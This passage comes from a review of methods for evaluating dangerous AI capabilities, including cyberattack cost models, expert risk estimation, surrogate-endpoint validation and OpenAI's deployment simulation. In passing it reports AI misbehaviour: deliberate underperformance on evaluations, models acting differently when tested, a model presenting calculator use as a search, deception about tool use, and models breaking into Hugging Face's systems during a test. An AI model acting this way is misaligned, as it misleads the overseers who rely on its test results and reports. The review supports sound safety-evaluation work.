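The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways to test a model against a threat model. In one, the *bottleneck assessment*, evaluators test for the capabilities that experts believe would remove a barrier to severe harm. For example, if experts think novices fail to make biological weapons because they lack laboratory skills, evaluators test whether the model enables novices to carry out laboratory protocols. If it doesn't, the developer can argue that the barrier would remain even if everyone had the model.

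This argument, like any inability argument, fails if the experts have missed a route to harm. The Forum's example is a model that is bad at thinking up new biological threats, which experts regard as one bottleneck, but helps an attacker in ways nobody tested.

The evaluators also have to choose a performance threshold. They often set it at expert level, so if novices using the model perform well below experts, they take this as evidence that the barrier remains. This assumes that people well below expert level don't pose an unacceptable risk. The result also applies only to one model with today's tools. A model may reach the threshold next year with better tools, or an attacker may combine a model that produces good ideas with another that is good at carrying them out.

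In a *threat simulation assessment*, evaluators stage a large part of the attack from end to end. They might measure uplift among novices who attempt a harmless version of the core laboratory work, or check whether an autonomous agent can find and exploit new flaws in a test network without human guidance. Evaluators don't have to know in advance which step is the bottleneck, because any step that stops the novices or the agent will affect the result.

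In a simulation, the harmless version has to be as hard as the real task in the ways that matter, and the participants have to resemble the attackers. The organisers usually supply a laboratory, materials and a clear goal, which a real attacker would have to obtain or work out, so success rates in the trial may be too high. A null result may also mean that the trial was too small to detect an effect. With 75 people in each group, a trial would usually miss a doubling of the success rate from 5% to 10%.

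The Forum describes a sequence in which developers first compare the model with older ones, which takes little effort, then run bottleneck tests, and then simulate the threat if the model gets past every barrier they can identify. Bottleneck tests take between a few days and a couple of weeks. Simulations require so many resources that the Forum suggests running them periodically to assess the risk from AI models generally, instead of for every release. They can also show what bottleneck test score corresponds to success in a realistic setting. This may be their most valuable use, since the line between a safe score and a dangerous one otherwise depends mainly on expert opinion.

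### What each stage of a cyberattack costs

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) quantify the bottlenecks in cyberattacks. They argue that the main danger of AI in cyberattacks is that it could remove much of the expense, time or skill that some stages used to require. For example, finding a previously unknown flaw can take experts months, so only well-funded groups have been able to carry out some attacks.

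They started from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past breaches, and chose seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks through unknown flaws. They divided each into the seven stages of the Cyberattack Chain, a scheme from the defence company Lockheed Martin:

- reconnaissance, or researching the target
- weaponization, or preparing the malicious software
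- delivery of that software to the target
- exploitation of a flaw to run it
- installation, which gives the attacker a lasting foothold
- command and control, or communicating with the compromised machines
- actions on objectives, such as stealing data or shutting systems down.

Ten offensive security experts at Google then estimated the resources needed to repeat thirteen major attacks from 2010 onwards, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. For each stage, they estimated the direct expenses and the working days a median-skilled Google security expert would need without AI tools. Two experts estimated seven of the attacks, and one expert estimated each of the other six, with comments from a colleague. The researchers valued working time at a salary of $500,000 and called any stage that took at least 10% of an attack's total resources a bottleneck.

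| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% | $8,300 |

The $525,000 average for actions on objectives covers thirteen cases but comes almost entirely from one, the SolarWinds attack. Without it, the average is $16,500.

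Cost shares let an evaluator work out how much a saving at one stage matters to the whole attack:

*total saving = sum over stages of (stage's share of the cost × fraction of that stage's cost saved)*.

A model that cuts the cost of one stage of an attack by a larger percentage can still be much less useful to the attacker, if that stage is a small part of the total cost. Cutting 90% from a stage that accounts for 5% of the total saves 4.5% overall, so a fixed budget covers about 5% more attacks. Cutting 50% from a stage that accounts for half the total saves 25%, so the same budget covers a third more.

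Bottlenecks also move as costs fall. If AI cuts the cost of weaponization and reconnaissance by 90% in an attack with the average shares in the table, the total falls by about half. Command and control still costs the same, but its share of the total rises from 6% to nearly 13%, so it becomes a bottleneck. Evaluators therefore have to repeat the analysis as models improve. Rodriguez and colleagues compare this to measuring inflation, with a "basket" of typical attacks in place of groceries.

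The shares apply to a competent professional at Google. A stage that takes the professional two days may be impossible for a novice, no matter how much time or money they spend. The ranking of stages could therefore be quite different for the weaker attackers that many capability thresholds focus on.

For each bottleneck, Rodriguez and colleagues propose measuring how long the model takes compared with a person, how often it succeeds, how much expertise its user needs, and how easily it can repeat the task on many targets, then combining the results into a "cost differential score". Their published experiment did not produce this score. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model long since superseded, 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges chosen to cover the bottleneck skills, and it solved 11. It succeeded 40% of the time on operational security (avoiding detection and identification), 30%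 on malware development, 11% on reconnaissance and 6% on exploiting flaws. The researchers concluded that it could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and drew a heatmap of where it might reduce their costs.

To measure how much work a model saves, evaluators would have to time people doing the work with and without it. Those solve rates don't measure this. A model that solves 30% of malware tasks might save a programmer more than 30% of the work if its failed attempts are easy to repair, or nothing if checking its code takes as long as writing it.

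### Estimating every factor

Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, which works on managing AI risks, use a six-step method that estimates probabilities instead of costs. Costs combine time, money and knowledge, which evaluators have to convert into a common unit, whereas a probability means the same thing in any field. They accept that cost models may give a simpler notion of uplift, and they use costs to estimate how many attacks people will attempt.

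To choose scenarios, evaluators list kinds of attacker, target and method of attack. For cyberattacks this gives 560 combinations, so they drop implausible ones, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence systems. They keep combinations that have been common and those where AI seems likely to help most, and add a few novel elements.

Evaluators build a model of each scenario from the four factors in the formula given earlier: actors, attempts per actor, chance of success and damage per success. Suppose 50 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, 4% of attempts succeed, and each success does $500,000 of damage. The expected harm is $10 million a year. Then suppose an AI model attracts ten more groups, lets each group make 15 attempts, and raises the success rate to 6% and the damage to $550,000. The expected harm almost triples to $29.7 million a year, although a test of the success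 rate alone would show only a 50% increase.

Murray and colleagues break the chance of success into steps and keep splitting them until an expert could reasonably estimate each one. If every step has to succeed, they multiply the probabilities. If an attacker can try several independent routes, they calculate the chance that at least one works. For instance, two routes with chances of 30% and 20% give 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%.

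They then estimate a baseline, meaning what every factor would be without AI, from historical rates, incident reports and case studies, and have at least one expert in the field review each scenario. To test this review, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities in one scenario, rewrote the reasons to match, and sent it to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. For example, they had raised the chance that attackers manage to run their code on the victim's systems from 50% to 85%, and he suggested 60%.

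This result is encouraging, but the test was small. Its only reviewer knew that the scenario might contain falsified values, and two of his three objections were mild ones that the numbers seemed a little high. The published record gives his comments only on the three false estimates, so readers can't tell how often he objected to the genuine ones. Someone who objected to nine of the twelve estimates at random would catch all three false ones 38% of the time. The experiment also tested only baseline estimates, which are easier to check against experience than estimates of what AI will change.

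**Choosing key risk indicators.** A *key risk indicator* is a measurable quantity that serves as evidence for one parameter of the risk model. It could come from an uplift trial, from red-teaming or from incident reports. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks, because trials and red-teaming are expensive and soon out of date, and incident reports involving AI are still too scarce. They have three main criteria:

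- The best models must still score well below the maximum.
- Researchers must accept the benchmark as a meaningful measure, as shown by citations and its use on influential leaderboards.
- The tasks must correspond to behaviour in the scenario, and experts in the field must confirm this.

For convenience, they also exclude benchmarks that rely on an AI judge, since changing the judge would change the scores. They prefer a few realistic tasks to many multiple-choice questions. And they need tasks they can rank by difficulty, because they assume that a model that solves a hard task can solve all the easier ones.

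The relevance criterion matters most. Citations show that researchers use a benchmark, but that is weak evidence that it measures what it is meant to measure. A test that every leading model passes can no longer distinguish between those models, but if it is a good test of the step it covers, the result suggests that the step is no longer a bottleneck. Evaluators should record this finding before they drop the test.

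To estimate the uplift, the researchers select about five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty for each parameter. For each task, they ask experts what the parameter's value would be if attackers had a model and that task was the hardest it could solve. A model counts as able to solve a task if it succeeds more than nine times in ten, and the experts assume that it mostly fails at anything harder. Their answers give points on a curve that relates test results to the parameter, which might be the chance that a criminal group can develop a certain kind of malware. When a new model comes out, an evaluator can find the hardest task it solves and read the parameter's value off the curve. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) had earlier made such a mapping from Cybench, a benchmark of capture-the-flag exercises.

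The experts follow the IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) protocol. Each expert first makes estimates alone. The group then discusses them, focusing on the largest disagreements, and each expert makes a second estimate, with no pressure to agree. The researchers combine these second estimates. For each value, experts give the lowest and highest plausible figures, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. Asking for the extremes is meant to reduce overconfidence.

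All this can take each expert up to a month of part-time work for a single risk model, and few people know both AI and the relevant field well. To save effort, the researchers don't estimate uplift for any step that already succeeds more than 85% of the time, because perfecting it would make the whole attack less than 18% more likely to succeed. Skipping one such step is reasonable, but perfecting four of them could nearly double the attack's chance of success.

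They also tried replacing the experts with a language model playing five cybersecurity professionals. Its estimates closely followed those of one of the two human groups. It was considerably more doubtful than the human experts about how much attackers would gain from a model that solves everything in Cybench, because the benchmark contains only capture-the-flag tasks.

To combine the estimates, the researchers use Monte Carlo simulation, because multiplying best guesses would hide how uncertain they are. They fit a probability distribution to each expert's range for each parameter. A computer then draws one value for every parameter, calculates the expected harm, and repeats this many times. The spread of results supports statements such as "we are 90% confident that expected annual damage exceeds $1 billion".

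In each round of the simulation, the computer takes all its values from the same expert, which can change the result substantially. Suppose an attack has four steps, and one expert gives each step an 80% chance of success while another gives each 40%. The attack then succeeds 41% of the time by the first expert's estimates and 3% by the second's, for an average of 22%. If the computer picked an expert afresh for each step, the average would be only 13%, and the simulation would understate how much the two experts disagree.

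*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the whole method to cyberattacks.

Gekker and colleagues prefer to base decisions on capability thresholds rather than directly on such estimates, because experts should be able to agree on whether a model has crossed a threshold, and they want any arguments settled while the test is being designed. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call capability an imperfect proxy for risk, but they warn that estimates for new kinds of catastrophe rest on debatable assumptions and may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. A developer could combine the two approaches by using a risk model to set a capability threshold and then testing models against it.

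### How far to trust the estimates

Splitting an attack into finer steps makes each step easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark. But it also forces the researchers to specify how the attack happens, and they will miss some ways. For example, an expert asked whether a state could break into a certain network can draw on experience of many kinds of break-in, which they can't do if asked about five steps of one break-in. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they don't split a step further when there is good data on how often it succeeds but not on how attackers achieve it.

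Risk modellers can account for missing routes with a "leak" term, the probability that the attack succeeds in some way the model leaves out. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity. If the listed routes give a 2% chance of success and the omitted ones would give 5%, the true chance is about 7%, more than three times the estimate. Small errors also compound over many steps. If an expert underestimates the probability of each of ten steps by a tenth, the overall estimate is about a third of the true probability.

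Several of their other simplifications also lower the estimate. They don't model how a higher chance of success might attract more attackers, and they say the method probably underestimates risks in which rare, enormous losses account for much of the harm. They also assume that benchmark results reflect what a model can do. If poor elicitation or deliberate underperformance lowers a model's scores, every estimate based on those scores will be too low. The researchers expect that this possibility would outweigh every other source of uncertainty if they included it. A low estimate from this method is therefore weaker evidence than a high one.

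Murray and colleagues define a benchmark's relevance as the similarity between its tasks and the step in the scenario, and they use the most relevant benchmark. This is another weak point, because a test can resemble a step without measuring what makes the step hard. For example, a phishing attack involves writing a persuasive email, but the attacker's main difficulty may be learning whom the victim trusts. A model could improve greatly at writing such emails without helping with that.

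They reply that the overlap is often imperfect, and that experts interpret the score to produce the estimate. The experts can discount a benchmark that misses the hard part, as the simulated experts did with Cybench. This helps, but the instructions also encourage experts to infer a model's broader abilities from the hardest task it solves. That inference depends on the usual correlation between skills, which, as the last section explained, can break down when a developer trains a model for one kind of task. The assumption that a model solves every task easier than its hardest one can fail for the same reason. Two models can solve the same hardest task but differ on easier ones, one of which may require the skill that attackers lack.

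Experts may also share a blind spot that discussion among them won't reveal. All ten experts in Rodriguez and colleagues' survey worked at Google, and all thirteen attacks predate the widespread use of AI by attackers. Murray and colleagues say that their choice of scenarios favours familiar attacks. In December 2025, they defended this choice by arguing that entirely new attacks, such as those in which an AI agent is itself the attacker, would probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next twelve months. Seven months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. One incident doesn't show that such attacks account for much of the expected damage, but it does show that a scenario that looked safe to leave out can occur within months.

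Murray and colleagues accept that two methods can agree and both be wrong. They want to register predictions before uplift trials begin and then compare them with the results. They also hope to use data from companies that track real attacks. One of their models predicts that once AI models get nearly full marks on a benchmark called BountyBench, the average ransomware group will carry out substantially more attacks that both encrypt and steal data. The rise should be large enough for those companies to notice, but attributing it to AI would be hard because AI models and attacks are both constantly changing.

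## How can a proxy be validated when the harm cannot be observed?

Medicine has the most developed theory of this problem. To learn whether a drug prevents deaths, researchers may have to follow thousands of patients for years, so they often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size. A measure that stands in for the outcome that matters to patients is called a *surrogate endpoint*. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, cite estimates that 20% to 78% of trials use one as their main outcome, depending on the disease and on how researchers define a surrogate.

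A surrogate can improve while the outcome it stands for gets worse. In the 1980s, doctors prescribed drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. Patients with many irregular beats were more likely to die, and the drugs reduced the beats, so they seemed likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's irregular beats, then randomly assigned the patient to the drug or a placebo. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had more than doubled the death rate. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients assigned to one of these drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 assigned to placebo.

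### Prentice's criteria and the surrogate paradox

In 1989, the year of CAST's first results, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal definition of a valid surrogate. As Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, report it, a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Write *Z* for the treatment, *S* for the surrogate and *T* for the true outcome. Bujkiewicz, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, list four criteria that researchers use to check the definition:

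- The treatment affects the surrogate.
- The treatment affects the outcome.
- The surrogate predicts the outcome.
- The surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect on the outcome.

In symbols, the last criterion is

*f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S)*,

where *f(T | S)* is the distribution of outcomes among patients with a given value of the surrogate. For anyone who knows a patient's surrogate value, learning which treatment the patient had adds nothing to the prediction. (Prentice was working on survival times and stated the condition in terms of the risk of death or illness at each moment.) Researchers check it by predicting the outcome from the treatment, then adding the surrogate to the model and seeing whether the treatment's coefficient disappears. Irregular heartbeats would fail, since a patient whose heartbeat was regular because of encainide was more likely to die than one whose heartbeat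 was regular anyway. But nobody could find this out without counting deaths.

Passing all four criteria doesn't show that the surrogate lies on the path from treatment to outcome. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) explains that a common cause can influence both the surrogate and the outcome, even in a randomised trial. Randomisation makes the two groups alike at the start, but researchers measure the surrogate after treatment, and the last criterion compares patients with the same surrogate value. Untreated patients with a healthy value may have been robust all along, while treated patients with the same value include frail people whose value the drug improved. These patients differ in more than their treatment, and the difference can hide a real effect of the drug or create the appearance of one.

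In the worst case, a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate is associated with a better outcome, but the treatment makes the outcome worse. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*. It can happen when the treatment also harms the outcome through a route that bypasses the surrogate, or when an unmeasured factor affects both the surrogate and the outcome.

The paradox can also arise when the treatment affects the surrogate in some people and the outcome in others. Suppose a drug is given to 100 patients. It restores a healthy surrogate value in 60 who would have survived anyway, and disturbs it in 20 others, who die as a result. The drug therefore increases the number of patients with a healthy value by 40 and the number of deaths by 20. Patients with a healthy value still survive more often than the rest, so checking only the correlation would not reveal the problem.

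### Comparing like with like, and trial with trial

*Hard, harder, hardest* (Wolfson and Henn, 2014) describes *principal stratification*, which deals with the common causes by sorting patients according to how the treatment would change their surrogate. Each patient has two potential surrogate values, one with the treatment and one without. The two values are the same for some patients and different for others. Because a patient's group is fixed before treatment begins, randomisation still ensures a fair comparison within each group.

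A good surrogate then has two properties. The treatment has no average effect on the outcome in cases where it wouldn't change the surrogate (*causal necessity*). The treatment does affect the outcome in cases where it would change the surrogate by more than some amount (*causal sufficiency*).

Each patient either receives the treatment or doesn't, so researchers see only one of the two surrogate values and can't tell which group the patient is in. They have to add assumptions, for instance that the treatment never lowers the surrogate. Identifying the group is easier if everyone has the same value without treatment, as with a drug's breakdown product that the body doesn't otherwise contain. Even then, nobody knows what value an untreated patient would have had on the drug.

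*Trial-level validation* avoids some of these assumptions by using many trials. Researchers calculate the treatment's effects on the surrogate and on the outcome in each trial, then test how well the surrogate effects predict the outcome effects across trials. They report the result as the trial-level *R²*, the share of variation in the outcome effects that the surrogate effects explain. This differs from the individual-level *R²*, which measures the association between surrogate and outcome among patients. A surrogate can do well on the individual-level measure but badly on the trial-level one, which matters more for judging a new treatment. Bujkiewicz and colleagues say that methods based on one trial are not sufficient, and NICE, the UK's health technology agency, makes a similar point in guidance that Weir and Taylor quote.

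Bujkiewicz and colleagues also describe a direct check. They hide one trial's final outcome, predict it from that trial's surrogate results and the data from all the other trials, and see whether the observed result falls in the predicted range. They repeat this for every trial.

### From drug trials to uplift trials

The medical papers do not discuss AI, so applying their scheme to AI is an argument by analogy. In an uplift trial, the treatment *Z* is access to a model, and the outcome *T* is completion of a harmless version of the dangerous task. The proxy *S* could be a benchmark score or a participant's progress at an intermediate milestone, and these two kinds of proxy must be handled very differently.

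A benchmark score describes the model rather than the participant, so it is closer to a laboratory measurement of a drug's strength than to a patient's blood pressure. In a trial of one model, every participant with access has the same score, and every participant without access has none. Knowing *S* is therefore the same as knowing *Z*, and Prentice's last criterion holds automatically. If the model raises completion rates, the other criteria hold too, so every benchmark passes, including the poetry test from the earlier example. A one-model trial can show that access to the model matters, but it can't show which of the model's scores explains why.

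Some participants reach a milestone and others don't, so researchers can test it as a proxy within one trial. But the test has the weakness that Shafie Khorassani and colleagues describe. Suppose participants try to reach a protected server on a practice network, and the proxy is whether they can first submit a correct written plan. Half the participants in each group have done this kind of work before.

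| | Correct plan | Reaches the server |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced, no model | 100% | 40% |
| Inexperienced, no model | 0% | 0% |
| Experienced, with model | 100% | 60% |
| Inexperienced, with model | 100% | 20% |

The model raises the share of correct plans from 50% to 100% and the share of participants who reach the server from 20% to 40%. Among participants with a correct plan, 40% reach the server in both groups. All four of Prentice's criteria hold, so the written plan looks like a perfect surrogate.

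In this example, however, the plan has no effect on whether people reach the server. The model helps because it also writes working code, which raises everyone's chance by 20 percentage points. Experienced people write better plans and reach the server more often, but the plans are not why they reach it. If the developer releases a version that writes plans but refuses to write code, everyone will again submit a correct plan, and an evaluator relying on the surrogate will predict that 40% reach the server. Only 20% will, the same as with no model.

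Principal stratification exposes the mistake. Experienced participants would write a correct plan with or without the model, yet the model still raises their success rate, so the plan violates causal necessity. An evaluator can detect this only by knowing who would have written a correct plan unaided. It would help to test participants' skills before the trial, or to have each participant attempt several comparable tasks, some with the model and some without, although people learn from one task to the next.

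Such an analysis also needs a model that affects the outcome. The laboratory trial mentioned earlier found no significant effect on completion, so it could not have satisfied Prentice's second criterion for any milestone. *Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation with Causal Mediation* (Hoefen, Flanders and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in medicine. It analyses a trial of solanezumab, an Alzheimer's drug that had shown no benefit, to estimate how much of the drug's effect on mental decline passed through the amount of amyloid protein in the brain. The estimates were close to zero, as expected, but the widths of their confidence intervals varied by up to a factor of 17 between reasonable ways of doing the analysis. This is a good reason to choose the milestones and the method before looking at the results.

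To validate a benchmark, evaluators need uplift trials of many models and a benchmark score for each. They can then check whether models with higher scores give more uplift, and hide each trial's outcome in turn to see if they can predict it.

Testing whether benchmark scores predict uplift across trials of different AI models is weaker than trial-level validation in medicine, for two reasons. First, Shafie Khorassani and colleagues describe trial-level validation as pooling several trials of the same treatment and surrogate, but each new AI model is in effect a new treatment, and a relation that held for last year's models may not hold for the next. Second, nobody assigns benchmark scores at random, so general ability can confound the comparison between models. Even a poetry test could predict uplift well across twelve trials if more capable models both scored higher on it and gave more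 uplift.

Evaluators could run an experiment to separate the effect of a single skill from that of general ability. They could train a copy of a model on one skill, such as troubleshooting, and randomly assign participants to use the original or the copy. If the copy scores higher on the troubleshooting test and its users complete more tasks, that would be much stronger evidence that the test is a causal proxy than any correlation between models. It would not be conclusive, because training rarely changes only one skill.

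Milestones are better suited to trial-level validation, because each trial measures the effect of access on the milestone as well as on completion. Suppose, for illustration, that across past trials the rise in completion averages two percentage points less than half the rise in the milestone rate, and that 95% of new trials should fall within six points of this line. A model must then raise the milestone rate by more than 16 points before evaluators can be confident that it raises completion at all. Weir and Taylor call this kind of minimum the *surrogate threshold effect*.

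Ruling out danger requires the opposite limit. If a developer will accept an uplift of at most 10 points, the milestone rate may rise by at most 12 points. A safety evaluator should worry most about a proxy that barely moves while completion rises, unlike a drug regulator, who worries most about a surrogate that improves while patients do worse.

Even a complete set of such trials does not measure the harm itself. Cardiologists eventually counted deaths, but AI evaluators count completed harmless tasks. Nobody can check by experiment how well these predict completed attacks, so *T* is itself a surrogate. Trials can, however, replace the assumption that a benchmark predicts a catastrophe with the smaller assumptions that any threat simulation makes about its task and its participants.

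### Five kinds of evidence for one claim

AI researchers have mostly approached validation through psychological and educational testing, where examiners have long had to measure things they can't observe, such as intelligence. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025) takes from this field the principle that validity is a property of the inferences people draw from a test, quoting Cronbach and Meehl: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same score can be good evidence for a narrow claim and poor evidence for a broad one. The paper's main example is GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A GPQA score can support a claim about how well a model answers questions of that kind, but a claim about general reasoning needs much more evidence.

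They distinguish a *criterion*, which an evaluator can measure directly, from a *construct*, which is abstract, like reasoning. They set out five kinds of validity. Suppose a model completes 30 of 50 exercises in a simulated office network, and its developer claims it can move through company networks undetected.

*Content validity* concerns whether the exercises cover what the claim covers. If all 50 start with a stolen password, they don't cover intruders who have to exploit misconfigured software. If some are really logic puzzles, they measure something outside the claim. Security experts can check this by listing the ways of moving through a network and matching each exercise to one of them.

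A score has *criterion validity* if it predicts a result that people already trust, such as success against professional defenders in a full exercise on a realistic network. Evaluators could compare scores with exercise results for current models, or use today's scores to predict the results of later exercises. If every model they test scores between 55% and 65%, they may find no relation even though one exists, because the scores hardly vary.

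*Construct validity* is whether the exercises measure this ability and not something else. It includes convergent and discriminant validity, and *structural validity*, which requires results to form the pattern that the ability implies. For example, if moving through a network undetected consists of finding passwords, reaching new machines and avoiding alarms, scores on exercises that need the same skill should correlate.

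*External validity* is whether the result holds outside the test. The simulated network may have 20 machines and one brand of security software, whereas a real company has thousands of machines and several brands. Defenders also change their software, so a result from January may not hold for networks in December.

*Consequential validity* concerns what happens when people act on the score. If a score above 50% triggers costly safeguards, developers have a reason to keep the score at 49% without reducing the model's ability. A company reassured by a low score may also delay improving its defences. Salaudeen and colleagues raise a similar worry about the EU's AI Act, which refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. If the benchmarks don't capture the risk, the classification gives a false sense of security.

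How much each kind of validity matters depends on the claim. If the developer claims only that the model can solve exercises like these, content and external validity matter most. If the claim is about a different measurable result, such as beating professional defenders, criterion validity matters most. A claim about an abstract ability requires all five. In every case, Salaudeen and colleagues want decision-makers to decide how much risk to accept before they see the evidence, and to demand independent replication when a mistaken claim could do great harm.

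Claims about catastrophic capabilities are the hardest to validate, because their ultimate criterion is a real attack. Salaudeen and colleagues say that evaluators who lack a usable criterion can argue through an intermediate construct, but this requires a map of how abilities relate to each other and to test results, which psychologists call a *nomological network*. They think AI evaluation lacks such a map. The audits of safety benchmarks described earlier suggest that it will be hard to draw, because results agree between tests of supposedly different abilities but not between tests of supposedly the same ability.

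The framework also accepts a test that reliably predicts what its user cares about, even if nobody can say what it measures. This is reasonable for ranking existing models but risky for a threshold that developers train against, because the training can make the test less predictive. In CAST, the surrogate predicted deaths until doctors began to change it with drugs.

### How often benchmark designers check

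In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) looked at what benchmark designers do in practice. They searched 46,114 papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences for those about language model benchmarks, and had 29 experts review the 445 that met their criteria. They use "construct validity" broadly, to cover most of the kinds of validity in Salaudeen and colleagues' list.

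Of the papers reviewed, 53.4% offered evidence of validity, but the reviewers counted fairly weak evidence, such as a designer's suggestion that a benchmark captured users' intentions better than earlier ones. Stronger checks were less common. Only 31.2% of the papers compared their results with a more realistic setting, the reviewed practice closest to testing a proxy against its target. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

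Of the papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Many designers also used whatever questions were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its questions therefore use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score wouldn't predict how well a model handles large numbers.

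These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it provides little evidence about the private tests that developers now use for dangerous capabilities. Those tests may be better designed, but outsiders can't confirm this without access.

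### Locking predictions before the outcome

A developer can also validate a measurement by using it to make a prediction, recording the prediction, and later comparing it with what happens. OpenAI did this for ordinary misbehaviour by its chatbot, using a method that Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call *deployment simulation* in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take recent conversations between users and an older model, remove the older model's last reply, and have the new model write one instead. A language model then grades the new replies for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, they grade real conversations with the new model the same way.

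The work covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden sexual content and deceiving users about tool use. They finalised these forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had updated the forecasting software after the model's release. They made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

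The simulation correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for OpenAI's standard test of prompts that had previously caused trouble. These cases include only forbidden content, because the standard test has no results for other misbehaviour, and only rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Across all the tracked kinds of misbehaviour with a change that large, the simulation was right 84% of the time.

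At least nine of those 13 cases must come from the retrospective analyses, not from locked predictions, because only four kinds of forbidden content changed that much with GPT-5.4. The comparison is still informative, but the phrase "92% against 54%" overstates the strength of the blind test.

The locked forecasts had mixed results. They were more accurate than the standard test for six of nine kinds of forbidden content, a difference that just reached statistical significance. Williams and colleagues had also predicted that the simulation would beat a simple rule that assumes every rate stays the same as for the previous model. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour but no better on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases where rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but the simple rule is bound to be wrong by at least that factor in those cases,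 and nobody knows in advance which they will be.

The forecasts in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) were typically close, with a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the releases. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2.

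To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. Because the conversations and the model were the same as in actual use, any difference in the rates had to come from the simulated environment, for example from tools that behaved differently. They estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. Before evaluators trust a simulated laboratory or network for uplift trials, they could run a similar check by using it to test a model whose effects they already know from a more realistic one.

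Another advantage of real conversations is that models don't easily recognise them as tests. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. A model that behaves differently when tested would therefore have little evidence that it was being tested.

None of this validates a forecast of catastrophic misuse. The method measures how often a model misbehaves with ordinary users, and OpenAI says it can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. If a million conversations contain no failures, the true rate could still be as high as three per million, which is a high rate for an event that could kill thousands of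 people. The replayed conversations also come from people who used the older model for what it could do. Someone planning an attack may start using a model only when it becomes good enough to help, and then try repeatedly.

OpenAI therefore presents the simulation as a complement to red-teaming and targeted tests of rare risks. Capability evaluators could still adopt the procedure, using uplift trials in place of user traffic. Before each trial, they would publish a forecast for each milestone and for the completion rate. Afterwards, they would check whether the forecast was more accurate than a simple rule, such as assuming the same uplift as for the last model. Progress would be slow because a trial gives evaluators only a few dozen participants per group and perhaps ten milestones, most of which will rise or fall together, while a release gives OpenAI millions of conversations to check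 its forecasts against.

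## Do biology test scores predict what people can do in a laboratory?

By early 2025, the best AI models outperformed most virologists on written questions about laboratory virology. On the *Virology Capabilities Test* (VCT), the best-known set of such questions, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists in their own specialties, according to METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Scores that high can't be used to argue that the models are too weak to be dangerous. But they don't show that the models are dangerous either, because something other than a lack of answers may stop an untrained person from working with viruses.

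### What a troubleshooting question leaves out

A VCT question describes a practical problem with a laboratory method and lists several statements about it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) counted a VCT answer as correct only if it selected every true statement and no false ones. The study's multiple-choice tests had 4 to 10 statements per question. Random guessing gets a four-statement question right one time in 16, and a ten-statement question about one time in a thousand. Virologists who could look things up, but not consult colleagues or AI, scored 22%. Because the marking is so strict, this score doesn't mean they would succeed only 22% of the time at the bench.

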